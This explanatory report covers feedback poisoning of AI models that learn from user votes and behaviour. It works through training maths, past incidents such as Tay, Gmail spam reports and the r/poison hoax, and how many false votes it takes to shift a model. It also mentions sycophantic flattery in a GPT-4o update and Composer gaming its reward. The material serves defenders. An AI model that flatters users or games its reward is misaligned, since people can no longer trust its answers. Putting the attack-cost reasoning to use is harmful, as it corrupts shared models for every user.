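# Malicious user feedback against AI models that learn from their users: attacks, defences and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

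## How deployed models learn from their users

Some AI systems keep changing after release because their developers train them on what users do. A chatbot company may collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers, and the maker of a coding assistant may record which suggestions programmers keep. User feedback is any such signal that a developer turns into training data. Online learning means updating a model repeatedly from data that arrives while people are using it.

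Learning from user feedback gives each user a little influence over a model that everyone shares. A user can abuse this influence through feedback poisoning, which means deliberately giving false or strategic feedback so that the next update changes the model as they want. This doesn't require a stolen password or access to the developer's computers. An unprivileged attacker, who has only an ordinary user's powers, chooses what to ask and how to react to the answer. The attacker can gain more influence by using Sybil accounts, which are many accounts that one person or group controls and presents as independent users. In the United States, whether feedback poisoning is illegal depends largely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

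### From a reaction to a new model

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published an unusually full account of how it trains its agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Composer takes a request in plain language, then reads files, runs commands and edits the programmer's code. The account, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dates from March 2026, according to an online course by Daily Dose of DS.

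Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug and Composer rewrites a dozen lines. The programmer might keep the edit, undo it or reply with a complaint. Software on the programmer's side records the reaction, and Cursor's data pipelines send it to the training system, along with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from other people's interactions with the same version of the model. Cursor converts this data into rewards, which are numbers that rate the model's actions. It then calculates how to adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Cursor tests the new version for significant regressions, using its own CursorBench among other tests. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and every later user gets a model partly shaped by the first programmer's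 reaction.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) several times a day. Speed matters because reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, works best when the data come from the same version of the model that the update will change. Jackson and colleagues say that even with fresh data, the training objective is noisy and needs large batches to make progress. Large batches offer some protection against malicious feedback, since one person's reactions are a tiny part of the total. They help much less on a rare subject, where a few determined users may supply most of the feedback.

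Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, which split users at random between two versions. For Composer 1.5, edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or error margins. For security, the choice of measures matters more than the size of the gains, because edit persistence and complaints are themselves user reactions, so a group that distorts the training signal could also distort part of the test. Cursor's fixed test suites avoid this weakness but can catch only the faults they cover. Even without an attacker, Composer learned ways to raise its reward without doing better work.

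The five-hour figure dates from March 2026. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* introduces that model's successor. By November 2026, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer among its models.

### Votes and behaviour

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user means to give, such as a vote or a report. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer interprets as a judgement, such as keeping an edit, abandoning a chat or sending an annoyed reply. Usage varies somewhat. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls heart-emoji reactions "implicit", though a user who presses a heart is deliberately expressing approval.

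Cursor's other model, Tab, learns from an action that sits close to the border. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, put the traffic at more than 400 million requests a day and explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

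$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so it pays to show the suggestion whenever *p* exceeds one in four. The real reward is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's size. Still, the example shows how an innocent design choice sets the price of an attack. Because the designers want suggestions to appear even when most users will decline them, one false acceptance outweighs two honest rejections and exactly cancels three. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

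Meta has described two ways of using reactions to its chatbots. In one, Han and colleagues trained a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to score answers, to predict whether a response would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so they built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. This gave each heart roughly a hundred times more weight, relative to messages without one, than it would have had in the original data. Training a chatbot partly on this score raised the rate of hearts by up to 28% in live tests. They acknowledge that user feedback is "occasionally adversarial", but they left adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to counter their effect. That reward penalises unsafe answers, so it might not penalise a false but harmless-looking claim about a company or a product.

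The other Meta system gives user feedback less influence over training. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested several signals from people chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger: hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written comments, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They trained models to predict these signals but found them unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often ignored an early clarifying question and voted only on the final answer, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured long-winded replies. Many votes also came at the end of a chat, when the model was saying something flattering. The team used only the predictors for "thumbs up" and "continues", and only to help choose which sample answers went into a training set. The main reward came from trained annotators' judgements. A false vote can still affect such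 a system, but only by changing the ranking of answers that other models have also scored.

Some research systems instead make each reaction count for more. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), a model turns one user's feedback on one task into a marking scheme, makes several more attempts at the task in a copy of the user's workspace, and learns from the marks it gives itself. A misleading complaint could therefore set the standard for every extra attempt. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that shoppers' behaviour mainly improved the recommendations, while their comments in conversation mainly improved the replies. This gives developers a reason to collect both kinds of feedback, but doing so gives an attacker two channels to choose from.

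### From every event to every few months

The shortest possible cycle is an update after every event. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding assistant that converts each piece of feedback into a reward and immediately updates a bandit, a simple learner that estimates which of several options yields the highest reward. If the user gives explicit feedback, the system ties it to the event the user was judging. Otherwise, it has to work out which earlier event the user's behaviour refers to. The system does not learn twice from the same event, which is a basic protection against replayed feedback.

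Frequent batches are more common for large models. Tab takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and gather the data for its next step, and Composer took about five hours. The small model in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) learns nightly. Meta deployed eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. Jackson and colleagues, writing about Tab, consider their pace unusual and say that most other providers release a new model only every few months.

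Frequent updates help both attackers and developers. With a two-hour cycle, an attacker quickly learns whether an attempt has worked and can adjust the next one, while the developer has little time to inspect the data. The developer can also correct a fault by retraining the model the same day. A cycle of several months collects far more feedback from honest users and leaves time for human review, but a harmful change that gets past the review may stay in place until the next release.

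### What the chatbot companies do with votes

Of the large chatbot providers, OpenAI has given the most specific account of how it uses feedback, mainly because an update went wrong. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update of 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that the votes had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes votes as one of the signals the company uses to teach its models. Votes have therefore been used to train a chatbot with a vast public, but in 2025 they were one reward among many, in updates that came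 months apart.

Voting can also override a user's privacy settings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if users who have opted out of having their chats used for training vote on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Users can therefore offer a particular conversation for training by voting on an answer in it.

Anthropic and Google reserve similar rights without describing how they use them. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user of its consumer products votes on a response, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train models on the feedback. Anthropic's notice for commercial customers has much the same terms. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that specially trained teams review feedback together with the associated chats, and that the company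 uses this material to develop its machine-learning technologies. Even if a user has switched off the setting that saves activity, submitting feedback sends Google up to the last 24 hours of chats.

These notices state what the companies may do, but not how much weight a vote carries or whether a given vote reaches training at all. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google keeps reviewed feedback disconnected from the account. This protects honest users' privacy, but it also makes it harder to notice later that a hundred similar votes came from one person, unless the company checks before it removes the link.

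### What a vote does to the weights

A developer can use votes to train a reward model, as Meta did with hearts. The reward model learns to predict how users will vote, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A false vote can therefore affect answers that nobody voted on. Other methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the votes. These are forms of preference tuning, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

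Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, learns from pairs. For a prompt *x*, a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\big)\big], \qquad r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)} \quad \text{for } i = w, l.$$

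Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y*, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model before the update. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is an average over the data. The formula trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference, by more than that of the rejected answer. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. Each pair changes the model most while the model still ranks the two answers wrongly.

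Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single verdicts, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right], \qquad r_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{after an upvote}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{after a downvote.}\end{cases}$$

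Here $r_\theta$ measures how much more likely the answer is under the trained model than under the reference model, and $z_0$ measures how far the trained model has drifted overall. The weight $\lambda_D$ sets how much upvotes count, $\lambda_U$ sets how much downvotes count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies. The objective favours making upvoted answers more likely, and downvoted answers less likely, by more than the model's overall drift. Shifting the model indiscriminately gains nothing, because $z_0$ rises too.

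Neither formula accounts for whether the voter was honest. When an update starts from the reference model, $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero, so every upvote under KTO starts with the same weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's weight shrinks as $r_\theta$ becomes extreme, and suggest that this helps KTO ignore mislabelled data. But the weight falls slowly at first. With β at 0.1, their usual default, and $z_0$ at zero, an answer that training has already made ten times likelier still gets about 99% of its original weight.

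DPO can turn a narrow majority into a large change. Suppose that a share *p* of the comparisons for one prompt favour answer *a* over answer *b*, and the rest favour *b*. The DPO loss for that prompt is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_\theta(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10. An even split leaves the odds unchanged, while a 55 to 45 split multiplies them by about 7.4. Real training usually stops short of this minimum, and training on other prompts changes the same weights, so the figure is an upper limit on the effect. Even so, it shows why a modest number of false votes could matter on a question where honest users are few or divided.

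### Why behaviour is as easy to fake as a vote

Implicit feedback can look more trustworthy than a vote because people give it without thinking about it. *Learning through Discernment* argues that politeness doesn't distort honest users' actions, since a customer who politely gives up still buys nothing. Earlier work that it cites found implicit signals more useful than explicit ratings. But an attacker can produce these signals deliberately, and the developer's records show what a user did, not why. A kept edit looks the same whether the programmer liked the code or wanted the model to write more code like it. An attacker can also continue a chat with one more message or express dissatisfaction in a sentence. The system in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) computes its reward partly from keywords in the user's next message.

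Honest feedback also makes malicious feedback harder to spot, because ordinary users often react strangely too. They vote late, reward flattery and leave for reasons unrelated to the answer.

Implicit signals are harder to exploit when they come from common behaviour, which produces far more honest data than a button that one user in a thousand presses, so an attacker needs more false events to have an effect. They are also harder to exploit when the action takes money or effort. A purchase that the customer keeps is expensive to fake in bulk, and *Learning through Discernment* notes that returned items and cancelled bookings can later reveal a poor outcome. A developer who wants signals that resist manipulation should consider how much money or effort each one takes to send, which matters more than whether it is explicit or implicit.

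### Neighbouring attacks

Feedback poisoning changes a shared model's weights through users' judgments. Several better-known attacks lack one of these elements and need different defences.

Prompt injection places instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's wishes. It works within one conversation and doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user starts with the same model.

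An attacker can also publish false web pages in the hope that a developer's crawler will gather them for training. This does change the shared model, but the attacker writes the training text and needs no account or vote. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls only the prompt and the vote, while the model always writes the text. Screening documents from the web therefore does not screen the conversations that users vote on. Most earlier research on poisoned preference data assumed a more powerful attacker who could write both the question and the answer.

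Many assistants also keep a memory of each user. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, a user's reaction adjusts only that user's stored preferences, so someone who gives false feedback mostly worsens their own results. False feedback can affect other users if the developer pools those memories or trains the shared model on them. A practical test is whether one account's feedback can change what other users see.

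Feedback poisoning can be indiscriminate or targeted. An indiscriminate attack is meant to degrade the whole model, for instance by rewarding bad answers on every subject. It takes a lot of feedback, and ordinary quality tests have a fair chance of catching the result. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on a chosen subject and leaves the rest intact. Hillel and colleagues planted false claims with only hundreds of interactions and saw no noticeable loss on standard benchmarks, so a developer who tested only for general ability would probably have released the altered model.

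## Attacks on record and what they show about the threat

The best-documented campaigns of false feedback targeted a spam filter. The most famous attack on a chatbot, against Microsoft's Tay in 2016, is harder to interpret because public accounts don't make clear how much Tay learned from its attackers.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on 23 March 2016. Anyone could chat with it on Twitter, Kik or GroupMe. CNN (2016) reported that in less than a day Tay was posting tweets that praised Hitler and wished death on feminists. Anyone could notice the attack because the tweets were public. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst of them, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article on Tay in the same database, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours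 of release, after more than 96,000 tweets.

Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft's research division, apologised in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces. He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot. It had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not this kind. Lee promised to bring Tay back only once Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. The Next Web (2016) pointed out that the company did not explain what the vulnerability was.

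CNN described two tricks. Users could tell Tay to "repeat after me", and it would tweet whatever they wrote next. This requires no learning, since a model with frozen weights could do the same. Other users got Tay to agree with hateful statements. That might have been learning, but the conversation itself can also lead a chatbot to agree. A change in what Tay said to people who had not provoked it would be clear evidence of learning, but none of these accounts documents one systematically. Some tweets may not have been the model's own work. Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post noticed nearly identical replies about gender equality and suspected that Microsoft's staff had begun to edit Tay's output.

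Some evidence suggests that Tay did learn. CNN reported that it picked up new language as people talked to it, and Lee wrote that Microsoft had expected the AI to improve through interaction. Tay's website, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, promised that the bot would get smarter the more you chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". That wording could describe either a memory of each user or a change to the shared model. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) calls Tay the canonical example of poisoning through a feedback channel and states that Microsoft used its interactions with users as training data. Siva Kumar worked at Microsoft and may have had inside knowledge, but the paper cites only Lee's statement for this claim.

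Tay is strong evidence that strangers will quickly organise to corrupt a public chatbot for fun, but it provides little evidence about how easily false feedback changes a model's weights. Unlike people who attack a model through votes, Tay's attackers wrote the offensive text themselves, so a filter on what users typed could have caught some of it.

### False "not spam" reports against Gmail

Gmail users can correct the spam filter by reporting that a message is or isn't spam. A filter that learns from these reports can keep up as spam changes, but spammers with Gmail accounts can submit false ones. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping to shift the boundary the filter had learned between wanted and unwanted mail. Google recorded at least four large attempts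 between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

This is a simple case of feedback poisoning. The spammers stood to profit because a filter that has learned to accept one kind of spam will deliver it to people who never touched the button. The accounts may not have been hard to get. Bursztein describes busy black markets in accounts and IP addresses, which grew partly because companies limit how much any one account or address can do.

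Bursztein doesn't say whether the attacks worked. He calls them attempts, and gives no figure for how much the filter shifted or how much extra spam got through. He also doesn't explain how Google noticed them or what it did at the time, although a chart in the post dates the campaigns, so Google could at least identify them in its data afterwards. He recommends limiting each user's share of the training data and testing new classifiers before they go live. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so an attacker who skewed one component would still have had to get past the others.

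The same post reports that in 2017 a group of users of the message board 4chan, with no obvious profit to gain, left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the rankings in Google's and Apple's app stores. App rankings may not come from a trained model, but the episode shows that a crowd can produce thousands of pieces of false feedback without being paid.

Bursztein also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake feedback is behind it. Google had seen many cases in which attackers gave fake likes to legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get an innocent person penalised. Likewise, if a chatbot developer finds a burst of false votes that favour one company's product, the company may have bought them, or a competitor may be trying to frame it.

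### Shared malware databases

Antivirus companies learn partly from each other. VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see how a range of antivirus products classify it. Other companies and researchers use those verdicts as labels when they train their own detectors, so one product's mistake can spread to other detectors. *Trust Under Siege* (2025), a study of false labels in Android malware detection, notes that a detector's quality depends directly on correct labels for both harmless and malicious apps.

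Kaspersky, a Russian security company, describes in a white paper on machine learning how attackers have caused antivirus scanners to flag harmless files. An attacker adds features typical of malware to a harmless file and gets it into a shared database such as VirusTotal. Once one scanner wrongly flags the file, the false verdict can spread to other companies. This harms people whose antivirus software then deletes or blocks something they need.

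In 2015 two former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that Kaspersky itself had spent years tricking rivals' products into flagging harmless files. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* lists Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the alleged targets and gives retaliation against smaller firms that copied Kaspersky's work as one alleged motive. The former employees said that some rival products had disabled or deleted important files on customers' computers. Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, called the story "complete BS" and said that the firm had been a victim of such attacks. Krebs on Security (2015) then interviewed the head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, who said that both Dr.Web and Kaspersky had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted other firms' verdicts. The sabotage remains an allegation by anonymous sources, but even the Dr.Web head's milder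 account describes companies deliberately testing whether false verdicts would spread.

A second case concerns ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. Researchers at the security company McAfee investigated a surge of samples from one ransomware family and found that every sample had the same compile time. Someone had used metame, a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code, to turn one file into many mutant versions. Some of the mutants would not run, but antivirus products still classified them as the same ransomware. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the episode as poisoning, because a detector that trains on broken samples may learn the wrong features. But its entry doesn't identify a culprit or a detector that got worse. Somebody checking whether rewritten malware could escape detection might have left the same traces, so the intent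 to poison is an inference.

In these attacks, the attacker supplies the content and antivirus products supply the label, which reverses the roles in an attack through votes. A developer who checks where the content came from but trusts the labels has checked only half of each training example.

### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for American adults. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, cite Tay as an example of what adversarial users can do. Meta planned to train the model on public conversations in successive large batches, and did not update it while people were using it. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, and after a thumbs down they could choose a reason, such as "nonsensical" or "inappropriate".

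Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, studied the first three and a half months, which produced 227,637 conversations and 94,428 votes. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure, which they admit is fairly arbitrary, about 30% of participants were baiting the bot or sending it toxic messages. To check whether these people also voted dishonestly, they had three crowdworkers judge each of several thousand replies.

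Share of BlenderBot 3's replies that crowdworkers judged good:

| What the user did | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Did not vote | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked the reply | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Marked it inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked it off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked it nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |

In adversarial conversations, a liked reply was still more likely to be good than a reply without a vote, though the gap was about four percentage points instead of seven. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from these conversations was genuine. People who enjoy provoking a chatbot may still vote honestly when it talks nonsense.

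In standard conversations, when apparently well-behaved users marked replies as inappropriate, crowdworkers judged 44% of those replies to be good. Some of these reports probably reflect honest disagreement about taste, and some may be careless clicks. A developer who treated every doubtful report as an attack would accuse many innocent people.

Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller version, with 3 billion parameters, to imitate its users. Adding users' messages to the training data lowered the share of replies that an automatic scorer rated good, from about 83% to 79%. Toxic messages may explain part of this drop, as may differences between how people and chatbots write. Training directly on the raw votes brought no significant gain. In the finished model, BlenderBot 3x, 94.4% of replies were judged good, against 85.3% for the original, but by then the team had added crowdworkers' judgements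 and safety data, and had developed ways to discount trolls. The deployment therefore shows that a developer can get useful data from a hostile public, though doing so took a lot of paid checking.

It shows much less about careful attackers. The classifier looked for unsafe language, which someone trying to plant a false claim about a company has no reason to use. It would have classed the conversations of polite users as standard, even if those users were voting together.

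Users can also give harmful feedback without planning to. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised the model's answers after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The user may simply have been pleased, but a developer who trained on that praise would still be rewarding the behaviour that safety training was meant to remove.

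### The movement to poison AI

Poison Fountain, a project launched in early January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An anonymous insider told The Register that the members worked for major American AI companies. Landymore thought it was too early to tell how many sites would take part, or whether the companies could easily filter out the data.

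A Reddit group with similar aims also started in January. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) calls it r/poison and gives it 46,000 followers by August, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) calls it r/poisonai. In June its members invented a story that President Donald Trump had died of rabies after being bitten by Vice President JD Vance, who had also died. One post gave Vance's age as 205. WKNA49, a site presenting itself as a news outlet, published the story as real, and Search Assist, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, repeated it as fact. After press coverage, DuckDuckGo corrected the answer, planned further updates and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

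DuckDuckGo's language model probably looked up the false information, although Gray writes that the model "absorbed" it, which suggests learning. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant pages and writes a short answer from what it finds, with links to one or two sources. The false answer cited WKNA49, and DuckDuckGo could correct it without training a new model.

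One person can get chatbots to repeat a false claim. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named its author the world's best hot-dog eater among tech journalists. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. It helped that nobody else had written about the subject. Chatbots are less likely to repeat false stories on contested subjects. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), with help from the monitoring company NewsGuard, tested falsehoods spread by foreign states and found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back. AI summaries in search engines did less well, but also pushed back more often than not.

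For operators of systems that learn from feedback, the most useful evidence here is that people will organise to mislead AI. A group devoted to doing so has 46,000 followers, and some of them coordinated on a single false story and kept it going until a product repeated it. They say openly that they want to do harm, although *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* (Schurter, 2026) describes the rabies hoax as sabotage meant to draw attention to AI's problems. That difference in purpose could matter legally. But following a group takes one click, and the reports don't establish how many followers did anything more. Nor do they describe members casting false votes on a chatbot's answers. Such a group could presumably organise a voting campaign, but the web hoaxes don't show whether the votes would change a model.

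### No confirmed attack on a commercial language model

No confirmed case of feedback poisoning against a large commercial language model seems to have become public. The closest is the 2025 GPT‑4o update that made the model flatter users. User votes probably contributed to the flattery, but OpenAI blamed its own changes, not an attack.

A quiet, targeted attack could easily go unrecorded. Hillel and colleagues describe the malicious feedback in their experiments as "protocol-compliant", so a security team would have no break-in to discover. Chatbots already make false statements and write insecure code without being attacked, so a user who runs into one more mistake can't tell whether votes caused it. To find out, the developer would first have to suspect an attack and then trace the wrong answer back to particular votes, which may no longer have names attached.

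The known cases became public for unusual reasons. Tay posted its remarks on Twitter, where anyone could read them. The rabies story was absurd, and its inventors enjoyed the attention. The attacks on Gmail are known because someone at Google published a chart. A fraudster who had taught a chatbot to recommend a worthless investment would keep quiet, and a developer who found out might prefer to fix the model without disclosing the weakness.

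The lack of reports may also mean that such attacks are rare or usually fail, and there are good reasons to think this might be so. A spammer can check on progress by sending another email and seeing whether it arrives, but someone voting on a commercial chatbot's answers usually doesn't know whether the votes will be used in training, and may have to wait months for the next model to find out. A false web page can produce a visible result within a day, so for now it is probably the more attractive method for most people who want an AI system to repeat a lie. That could change if search-based answers become harder to fool, or if more developers update their models as often as Cursor does.

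## Working out how much malicious feedback is enough

An operator can estimate the cost of an attack before one happens by working out how many false votes would change the system's behaviour and how much an attacker would pay to cast them. The number of false votes needed depends on how many honest people vote, how far they lean one way, and how much extra weight the system gives to recent votes.

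### Three simple cases

Suppose a system recommends an answer as long as at least half of its ratings are positive. One answer has 1,000 ratings, of which 600 are positive. If an attacker adds *x* false downvotes, the positive share becomes 600/(1,000 + *x*), which drops below half once *x* passes 200. The attack therefore takes 201 votes. Another answer, on a rare subject, has 40 ratings, of which 28 are positive. Users like it better than the first answer, yet 17 false downvotes are enough to sink it. In general, if an answer has *N* ratings and a share *p* of them are positive, the attacker has to add more than

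$$N(2p-1)$$

false downvotes. An attacker who can change existing votes, perhaps by taking over the accounts that cast them, needs only about half as many (101 and 9 in these examples), because each changed vote removes an upvote as well as adding a downvote.

Now suppose the system keeps a moving average, in which each new vote has a weight of 5%:

$$\text{new score} = 0.95 \times \text{old score} + 0.05 \times \text{vote},$$

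where an upvote counts as 1 and a downvote as 0. Seven false downvotes in a row take a score of 0.70 down to 0.70 × 0.95⁷, or about 0.49. The number of earlier ratings makes no difference, so an answer with a million of them is as easy to sink as one with a hundred. Developers have good reasons to favour recent feedback, since old votes may concern an older version of the model, but doing so throws away the protection that a long history would give.

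A moving average also recovers quickly. If honest votes are still 70% positive, two of them bring the score back above half on average, and twenty bring it to about 0.62. The attacker must either cast the false votes just before the system reads the score or keep casting them. Holding the score below half indefinitely takes more than two-sevenths of all new votes, or about 29%. Two false votes a week would be enough on a subject that attracts four honest ones, but a busy subject would take a huge effort.

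The total number of votes a system collects is therefore a poor measure of its safety. An operator with ten million votes may have thousands of subjects with only forty each. It makes more sense to calculate *N*(2*p* − 1) for every subject, counting only the votes that still affect the next update, and start with the subjects that have the smallest results.

### How small a coordinated group can be

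Researchers have studied the same problem from the users' side. According to *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), Hardt and colleagues formalised "algorithmic collective action", in which users coordinate their behaviour to steer a machine-learning model towards a shared goal. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that a very small share of users can gain significant control over a platform's learning algorithm. The share needed depends on how rare their chosen signal is in everyone else's data.

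A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a group makes up a share α of all users, and every member attaches the same signal, such as an unusual phrase, to the outcome the group wants. A share ξ of the other users happen to use the same signal with a different outcome. If the learner follows the majority wherever the signal appears, the group wins once

$$\alpha > (1-\alpha)\,\xi.$$

If one outsider in a thousand uses the signal, a group of about 0.1% of users is enough.

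The group could easily control how the model responds to an odd phrase that nobody else types, but that wouldn't mislead strangers. To affect them, the group has to pick words that strangers use, such as the name of a small company, and then outvote any strangers who also give feedback. That may not be hard, even when many people ask about the subject, because few people vote, as the scarcity of hearts in Meta's data suggests.

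Crowds face two problems. *Crowding Out The Noise* points to studies of free-riding, where members leave the work to others, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that when several groups act at once, the outcome depends on their sizes and how far their aims agree. One person with Sybil accounts avoids both problems, so it is little reassurance to an operator that few people would join a public campaign.

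### Attackers who adapt to each update

So far the attacker has cast a fixed number of votes without watching what happens. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) examines what an attacker gains from knowing that the model learns from a stream of data. It studies two settings, which the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) explains. In the semi-online setting, the attacker cares only about the final model. In the fully online setting, the attacker cares about the model's behaviour throughout training. The paper's attacks did much better than attacks that ignored the order of the data. Order matters with the moving average, for example, because seven false votes sink the answer if they are cast at the end of the day, but their effect may have faded by evening if they are cast in the morning.

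Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attack*, treat the attack as a control problem. Honest and false feedback both change the model's weights, so the attacker checks the weights after each update and chooses the next piece of false feedback to steer them. They built one attacker that planned ahead using a model of the system and another that learned by trial and error. Both did almost as well as a "clairvoyant" attacker who knew from the start what kind of honest data to expect. Keeping other users' feedback secret may therefore protect a system less than its operator hopes.

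*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) calls a defence weak if a simple attack can reach its target with a few poisoned examples, and strong if no number of them would be enough. It works out when each case holds for a simple classifier with two possible outputs. A limit on votes per account means an attacker needs more accounts. A limit on how far all the feedback on a subject, taken together, can move an update might stop the attack altogether, but it would also slow honest corrections.

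### Why a bandit can be so cheap to mislead

A bandit algorithm learns by trial which option works best, such as which news article or advertisement to show. It has to balance exploitation (choosing the option with the best results so far) against exploration (trying the others in case they are better). One common method, ε-greedy, explores at random with a small probability that usually shrinks over time. Another, UCB, adds a bonus to the average result of options it has rarely tried.

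*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who can alter each user's reward before it reaches the algorithm. The attacker wants the algorithm to choose an inferior target option. Whenever the algorithm tries another option, the attacker lowers that option's reward just enough to keep its average below the target's. The algorithm then returns to the target by itself, and the attacker doesn't need to alter any more rewards until the algorithm next explores.

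The cost stays low because explorations become rare. If the chance of exploring in round *t* is 1/*t*, the expected number of explorations in *T* rounds is

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1T \approx \ln T + 0.58.$$

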